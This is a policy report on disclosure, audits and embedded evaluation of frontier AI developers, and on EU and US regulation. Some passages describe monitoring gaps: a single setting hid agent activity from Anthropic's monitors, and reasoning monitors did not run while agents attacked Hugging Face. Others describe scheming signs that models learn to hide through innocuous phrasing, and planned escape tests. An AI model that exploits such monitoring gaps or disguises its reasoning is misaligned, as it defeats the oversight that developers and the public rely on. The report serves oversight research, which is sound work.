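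A deadline like California's might not have helped. SB 53 limits critical incidents to certain cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm, and to models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An incident at a government website may not qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to a Californian office, which may pass it on to state and federal bodies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. A duty to notify whoever was affected, and then the public once the affected systems were secure, would deal with both problems.

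### When silence counts as bad news

By one economic argument, developers should disclose a great deal even if no law requires it. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their products, buyers should treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose every developer has a verified safety score, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers know all this. If everyone stays silent, readers assume each developer has the average score, 50. Any developer that scored above 50 then gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the remaining developers average 25, so any that scored above 25 have a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst have nothing to gain, and readers can infer that any developer still silent scored badly.

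The argument fails if readers don't know which evidence exists. Suppose only 900 of 1,200 developers ran the test, and readers can't tell which. The 300 untested developers would average 50 if tested. Among the 900 with results, 300 scored below about 33, with an average of about 17. If those 300 stay silent along with the untested 300, the 600 silent developers average about 33. Readers will therefore assume a score of 33 for any silent developer, so one that scored 20 does better by saying nothing. A third of the developers that ran the test can hide bad results this way.

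The more tests a developer runs, the more easily it can hide bad results by publishing only the good ones. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Suppose that an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one safety test. If a developer runs five independent tests, the chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A developer that reports only passes would then have at least one to report for most unsafe models.

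How much a pass should reassure a reader depends on which other tests the developer ran. For the table below, suppose also that 20% of models are unsafe and that a safe model passes each test with probability 0.95.

| What the developer did | What it published | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ran one test | One pass | about 7% |
| Ran five tests and chose a pass | One pass | about 17% |
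| Ran five tests and reported them all | Five passes | less than 0.1% |

A reader who sees a single pass can't tell whether the right figure is 7% or 17%. The last figure is too optimistic for real tests, which often share the same weaknesses. But publishing the full set of results still gives a reader much stronger evidence than publishing one chosen result.

Readers can catch some of this selection if the developer has to name its tests before running them. If its framework lists the tests for each new model, readers can see when a result is missing and can again take the omission as a sign that the result was bad. The developer could still run extra tests and publish only the favourable ones. But if it had to state that its list was complete, leaving out a failed test would make that statement false, and SB 53's prohibition could apply if the statement concerned catastrophic risk.

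### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public, from their training data to how people use their models. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 recorded in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. In a year, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's each fell by between two and six.

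The two averages may overstate how much more secretive companies became. They do not measure quite the same thing, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But they did find cases where a company withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

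Developers must give specific answers to score on the indicators. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists the sources of their training data as the public internet, outside partners, and users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives that answer a score of zero on a question about how the company acquires data.

For safety claims, the missing items matter more than the average. Most companies published test results, but many gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model memorized the answers. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but see little reward for a high one.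 If so, the pressure that Grossman and Milgrom described affects only companies near the bottom of the ranking.

Safety frameworks do worse against a more demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are for the companies' 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced the one assessed. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion would have scored 54%, which makes it harder to argue that the whole benchmark is impractical.

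Vague wording partly explains the low scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company promises only to consider a pause, outsiders can hardly show that it broke its promise. SB 53 may make this worse, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear justification. SB 53 also requires developers to justify each material change, which should at least make further weakening easier to notice.

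They also acknowledge that a framework may not match what the company does. A developer with strong internal practices may describe them poorly, and another may publish detailed commitments and ignore them. Without an independent audit, outsiders can't tell whether a framework reflects a developer's practices. They can more easily tell when a developer fails to publish something. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

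### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published years of internal measurements of its models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-3.5 was choosing between about 2.7 options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says a later model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 2.1 options. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

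In the release, OpenAI makes a public prediction. If a model reaches 0.69 without new abilities of that kind, anyone can point out that OpenAI was wrong, provided the company publishes that figure too. Outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's figures to check them, however, because the company measured them on text from its own internal codebase. A partner with access can apparently compare its own model with OpenAI's. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) reports that Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

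Comparing scores across the industry would be harder. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that developers use different training data and test sets, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, with no change in its perplexity. An accurate score would therefore tell readers something about a model's abilities, but it would not show that its safeguards work or that it behaves well.

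Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor their models. He did not set a first limit. Reuters noted that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). If each company measured itself on private data, its rivals would have to trust its figures unless it let someone in to check them.

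### Dangerous details, trade secrets and misreading

Publishing a test of a model's biological abilities in full could help someone misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. Readers would have to trust the third party only about those details and could examine the rest of the argument themselves. Developers might withhold too much, since they decide what counts as sensitive. If the report marks every omission, readers can at least see how often details are withheld.

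Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold information that would help a rival build a better model. Pachocki admitted that the perplexity figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked the company for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. An OpenAI team made a similar argument when it released data on how much AI speeds up the company's research. One member wrote, in a post quoted in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that by default only a few laboratories would see AI begin to improve itself, and that the public needs the data to discuss whether to slow down.

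IBM's score of 95 also shows that a company can disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business. But IBM, like the other two top-scoring companies, sells mainly to other companies, and may lose less by revealing how it builds its models than a developer competing to have the most capable one. OpenAI chose which secret to disclose. These examples support asking developers to justify each redaction, as SB 53 does, more than requiring them to publish everything.

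Some people worry that lay readers will misunderstand technical results. A newspaper might present a high score on a biology quiz as proof that a model can build a weapon, or a reader might take one passed test to mean that the model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues trace some of the confusion to reports that give too little detail. A developer may report that a model scored "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. STREAM would require the developer to describe those people and state which results, if any, would rule a dangerous ability in or out. Most of the public will never read these details, but specialists and journalists can use them to correct a misleading account, including the developer's own.

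That correction may come late. Wan and colleagues took a year to produce their 2025 index, even with AI agents helping to find the information, and a developer can release several models in that time.

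## The case for a trusted intermediary with private access

Better reporting cannot settle every safety claim, because some of the evidence needed is dangerous to publish or exists only inside the developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot give outsiders well-calibrated trust in frontier AI, and that independent experts should examine the confidential material on their behalf. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, written mainly at the research organisation GovAI) argues that these experts should work inside the company.

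Publishing the evidence for some safety claims would make those claims less true. If a developer says its filters stop people from getting help with a weapon, the exact thresholds at which the filters act are good evidence, but an attacker who knew them could stay below them. Anthropic made a similar argument in November 2026, after METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted the causes of the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, so the public at least got an outsider's estimate of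 the trend.

Other evidence is safe to publish but easy to misread. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company can monitor nearly all of one category of activity and still have a serious gap in another, and it takes someone who knows the company's systems to ask what the figure leaves out.

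Outsiders have the least insight into how a developer uses AI internally. The developer's agents write code, run experiments and help train other models, often with fewer restrictions than the versions it sells. Testing the released model may also not reveal what happened earlier in training. During one phase of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goal while appearing to follow instructions) can grow during training and then disappear from view, for instance because the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocuously. An evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint would then miss them.

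### An audit of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits in which auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The second task matters because a company's claims can be true but too modest to protect anyone. If auditors only verified claims, a developer could pass more easily by promising less.

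The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering with information, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would examine the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole from one component. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company leaves a copy of it poorly protected against theft.

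Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. The most sensitive material might go only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material were too sensitive even for those members, an AI system could summarize or analyze it for them. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen the audit's scope if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but would have no say in the conclusions.

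An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

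Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could expect to carry out such audits. They have relevant experience, but they also stand to benefit if demand for audits grows.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outsider can place in an audit's result. These differ from the Access Levels described earlier, which concern what a developer gives an evaluator. Higher AALs and broader audits require more access.

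| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | What the result supports | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, at the best standard of current practice | Much of the information the company supplies | Limited confidence, mostly about that system | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader view of risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Greater confidence, extending to company-level risks | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
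| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | Higher confidence about the whole company | Not yet feasible; research now, then early pilots |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | So little that the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | The highest confidence, even if the company had tried to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible; research now, with pilots after AAL-3 |

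At the two lower levels, the developer could have deceived its auditor about something important. To rule this out, an auditor would have to establish, for example, that the logs it received were complete and that the company had not left a training run out of its records. That is much harder than checking the records it was given. An auditor at AAL-2 can still make deception more difficult by comparing documents with systems and with what staff say, since a false account would have to be consistent across all three.

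People who rely on an audit therefore need to know its level as well as its verdict. A hospital might accept an AAL-1 audit of a model it uses to summarise notes. A government deciding whether a company has kept a promise to limit its training runs would have reason to want an AAL-4 audit, which nobody can yet provide.

### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues claim five benefits for this arrangement.

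The first advantage of on-site access is security. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the model or remove its safeguards. On site, evaluators can use the company's own devices in a secure room. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work this way, with read-only access to a bank's systems from a room they can lock.

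Embedded evaluators can also examine the live systems that internal safety depends on. Outsiders testing a developer's copy remotely would struggle to tell whether it was accurate, and the copy would soon be out of date. METR found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from Anthropic's monitoring, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

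Private access also lets evaluators adapt their inquiry to what they find. If a result looks odd, they can ask the engineer who built the system, request more logs or attend the meeting where staff discuss it. They may also notice when a document doesn't match what staff do.

Evaluators with private access may also find a weakness before it causes harm, and can test the repair under real conditions. If something goes wrong, they can start investigating sooner because they already know the systems and have the necessary agreements. But outsiders gain assurance from this work only if the evaluators can report what they find.

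One reason for developers to be cautious is that evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating evaluators from unrelated teams, logging what they do, screening what they take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can move there directly.

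Legal and reputational risks are harder to remove. Evaluators might discover that a system the company had publicly praised did not work, and a court might order them to hand over their records. Capital One, for example, had to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that accepts these risks is at a disadvantage to one that refuses to take part. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept these risks, because an assessment that could never embarrass them would provide little assurance.

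The work also takes time and money from both sides. METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis alone in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person at the developer would make each assessment quicker and cheaper to set up, but the intermediary would still have to do the reading and testing.

### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that developers and evaluators need to settle, with options for each.

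| Question | Options | Recommended starting point |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
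| When do assessments take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes; scheduled reviews only where continuous ones are not yet feasible |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work begins |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
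| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, an oversight body or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

To test monitoring, evaluators would send agent activity through the live system to see whether it registers, try to fool the monitors, and follow an alert to find out who reviews it and how fast. Detecting an attack is of limited use if nobody reads the alert until the attack is over. To test security controls, evaluators could instruct a capable model to try to escape from the restricted environment where the company runs its agents. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had yet tried this.

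As part of their work on alignment, evaluators would test checkpoints from different stages of training. Evaluators would also ask technical staff whether they expect their current methods to remain reliable for the next three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready.

Parity of access means that evaluators can see what the developer's own staff see when they do similar risk work, or what its senior alignment researchers see. The developer would grant further requests by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. This arrangement is harder to weaken than a negotiated list of documents, because the company couldn't restrict the evaluators without also restricting its own risk team. But evaluators with the same access as staff may also miss the same things. Anthropic's analysts overlooked the contractor platforms where its bioweapon filters were off, and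 evaluators could have missed them too unless they asked where else the company's models were running.

One argument for continuous assessment is that it is more likely than periodic reviews to catch a fault while it is happening. If a fault starts on a random day and lasts 30 days, a three-week review held once a quarter has about a 56% chance of coinciding with it, and one held once a year has about a 14% chance. Good logs would help evaluators find faults that had already ended, but logs can be incomplete, and in the meantime the public would have been relying on the previous report. A team that stays can also check whether the company made the repairs it promised. Because that team may grow too friendly with its hosts, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work on site review its findings.

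Quarterly reports would describe the scope, the findings and the evidence for them, the main limits, and any recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for rejecting the rest.

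Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of an assessment while still disclosing that it took place. This might persuade more companies to take part. Readers could treat a missing report as bad news, but they would not learn what was wrong or how bad it was. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend that evaluators keep editorial control.

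### The developers' own argument

Some of the most prominent support for embedded evaluators comes from the companies they would examine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wants evaluators inside each frontier company to verify that it follows its safety practices, to report incidents, and to help assess both the training process and the finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check these things "at the level of nuts and bolts".

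Amodei concedes that Anthropic's system cards and risk reports, which already run to hundreds of pages, do not solve the problem. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he writes (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic would still make that choice if the reports were longer. A resident evaluator who had seen the omitted material could at least report that something important was missing.

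Amodei also connects evaluators to his plan for a slower pace. Companies that agree to hold back would each worry that the others were secretly going ahead, and he expects voluntary standards to work better with "permanent embedded evaluators" to verify them. Published documents would be poor evidence of compliance, since a company could leave out a forbidden training run. But the first two assurance levels do not rule out that kind of deception either, so evaluators may be able to support an agreement between companies that mostly want to comply long before they can police one between companies that don't.

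Anthropic says it relies on evaluators because it cannot publish everything. It asks them to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks, and it wants them to understand its systems almost as well as it does. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company says that such evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about the models and speak directly to employees.

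Anthropic has an interest in private review, which lets it keep commercially valuable information from competitors. A favourable report from a respected evaluator could also reassure customers and regulators, and the Indian Express notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Brundage and colleagues argued for private access eight months before Amodei's essay. But Anthropic's judgement that a detail is too sensitive to publish deserves less weight than the same judgement from someone who gains nothing by keeping it secret.

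### Bank examiners, auditors and nuclear inspectors

Advocates of private access often point to industries where outsiders already examine confidential material. Anthropic's executives compare their arrangement with bank supervision, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Charnock and colleagues cite banking, nuclear power and meat production, in which US companies may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

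| | US bank examiners | US financial auditors | US nuclear inspectors | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the check | Statute gives examiners access | Law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited | Regulation gives inspectors access | The developer agrees to it |
| Standard | Banking rules | Accounting and auditing rules | Safety rules and licence conditions | Mostly the developer's own claims and policies |
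| Presence | Continuous at banks with assets above $500 billion | Recurring audits | At least two resident inspectors at each plant | Small teams at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Moving to the inspected company | Some senior examiners must wait a year | Senior audit staff must wait a year before taking certain financial roles | Government ethics rules apply | Depends on the contract |

AI evaluators have begun to work on site, as resident inspectors do. Critics think there are too few of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, he says, have whole teams of examiners and decades of established process. He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents.

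The number of people matters less when the rest of the system is strong. A nuclear plant may have only two resident inspectors, but they check it against detailed rules and work for a regulator that can order it to shut down. METR's six evaluators have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring of an AI agent, as well as whether Anthropic has it. If they conclude it doesn't, they can publish their view, but they can't make the company change anything.

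Legal power also protects the examiner's future access. A bank can't refuse its next examination because the last report was harsh, but a developer that invited its evaluators can decline to renew the arrangement, and the evaluators know this. The law is starting to change this. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. The developer would still choose the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing.

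The biggest gap is the lack of standards. When a financial auditor says that a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, investors know roughly what that means. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until they do, two competent evaluators could look at the same safeguards and reach opposite verdicts without either having made a mistake.

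Liability also differs between financial auditing and AI evaluation. Investors who lose money can sometimes sue an auditor that approved false accounts, which gives the auditor a reason to be careful. Proposals for AI evaluators have focused on protecting them from lawsuits by the developer. Evaluators need that protection because they may test less or soften a finding if they fear being sued. But it gives no remedy to people who relied on a careless report. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors only if they follow established best practice, and warn against leaving a gap in liability.

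The international system of nuclear inspection resembles the situation of AI evaluators more than the US system does. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examine agreed "strategic points" in the facilities that a state has declared, and the state may send someone to accompany them. Each inspector also needs the state's consent, partly so that the state can protect its industrial secrets. Developers that want to approve evaluators and limit their access can therefore cite a respected precedent. But the IAEA can also inspect without notice, and its main task is to account for nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and measure. AI evaluators have no comparable unit for measuring how well a model is aligned.

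Financial auditing also shows that trusted intermediaries can fail. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed even though a major audit firm had approved their accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics of Anthropic's arrangement see a similar risk of conflicts of interest and think only state regulation would be adequate.

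These industries show that companies can let outsiders see valuable secrets and stay in business. They are weaker evidence for trusting AI evaluators today, because much of people's trust in bank examiners and auditors comes from powers, rules and penalties that AI evaluators lack.

### Trusting the examiner instead

Sceptics object that private access replaces trust in the company with trust in an examiner, who could be mistaken, biased or too cautious to speak up.

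Proponents can answer that trusting an independent examiner is easier to justify than trusting a developer, because the developer earns money when it launches a model and the examiner should gain nothing from the launch. Brundage and colleagues want examiners to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving to or from the industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient examiner. Most people who read a system card also depend on an expert to explain it, so they would still have to trust someone if developers published the information.

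Examiners can also reduce how much others must take on trust. In the detailed reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend, evaluators would explain their reasoning and state what they could not examine. A critic without access could then find a faulty inference, and a second evaluator with access could check the underlying logs. The objection still mostly holds when an examiner gives only a verdict, because outsiders then have only the examiner's reputation to rely on.

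Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. How well this would work depends partly on how many audits there are to check. Suppose an auditor hides a fault in every audit, and the oversight body has a 10% chance of re-examining each one and always finds the fault when it does. The probability of catching the auditor at least once would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, after 20 audits, but only about 27% after three.

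An accounting firm has many clients, so occasional checks can deter it from covering for any of them. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and a specialist evaluator might complete three full audits in a year. To have roughly the same chance of catching an evaluator that covers for a developer within that year, the oversight body would have to re-examine about half of the evaluator's audits, and its staff would need much the same private access as the evaluator.

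## The case for a public authority as the intermediary

An oversight body that re-examined half of an evaluator's audits, with the same private access, would do much of the evaluator's job. Some people conclude that the intermediary should be a public authority, or a private body working under legal powers. They argue that only law can make an unwilling developer open its systems or act on an examiner's findings.

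Evaluators who depend on a developer's invitation have a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who writes AI bills, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her the same. A legal right of access would ease that pressure and also cover developers that would never have invited evaluators, some of which may have the most to hide.

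The power to act matters when a developer disputes a finding. If a company monitors its agents badly, a regulator with the right powers could order it to stop running them until it has fixed the monitoring.

### Testing by agreement

Government examiners often lack the power to demand access to a model or block its launch. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department but is not a regulator, and it has neither power. It tests models before release because developers agree to it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works on the same basis. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

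Such institutes can still do things private evaluators can't. Their staff can use classified knowledge of weapons to judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker. A developer may also trust a government with material it would not give to a small non-profit. But either side can lose interest in a voluntary agreement.

The US center's recent history shows the risk on the government's side. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

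CAISSI has also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more prominence and money. The center no longer publishes, so outsiders have little evidence for judging either claim.

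### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A developer may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but must then show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

A signatory sends its safety framework and a Model Report for each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Model Report explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and describes the tests behind that judgement. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

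The Code also requires developers to use independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluator, but if it uses none, it has to explain why to the AI Office, where an official with access to the Model Report can question a weak explanation.

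Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, examine the model itself, including its source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this work. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU has a public authority that can compel access and impose strong sanctions, although most of what it learns stays confidential.

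### Three American states

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits starting in 2028. The developer still chooses the auditor, and much of the audit depends on the developer's own safety framework, so an auditor could confirm that a company kept its promises even if those promises were modest.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies more on disclosure to the state. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report. The law does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, so the state depends heavily on what they tell it.

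California has begun by setting rules for auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026 and then ordered agencies to implement them faster. The state must publish its application criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. These laws help determine who may audit, but they do not yet require frontier developers to be audited.

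Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should go further, including whether it should require frontier companies to embed a verification organization in their laboratories, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. In 2024, he had vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the new order as a change of position amid public alarm over AI agents' attacks on other organisations.

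California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory state standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, have "sufficient access" to models and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

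Neither the Governor's announcement nor CalMatters' account of the report mentions a requirement to place verifiers on site. Ongoing assessment could mean stationing verifiers at a company permanently or testing its models remotely and often. The difference matters most for claims about a company's conduct, which verifiers cannot check by testing a model remotely.

The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. Auditors would then have less to fear from displeasing a developer, and careless work would be riskier for them.

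None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and CalMatters quotes the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, as promising to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Legislators could adopt those two proposals without creating the system of outside verification.

### Congress and the White House

A federal bill would apply similar duties nationally. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The duties would depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

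An earlier discussion draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies that failed to comply could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have given the US center a legal basis and $300 million over three years, ten times its present annual budget.

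The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

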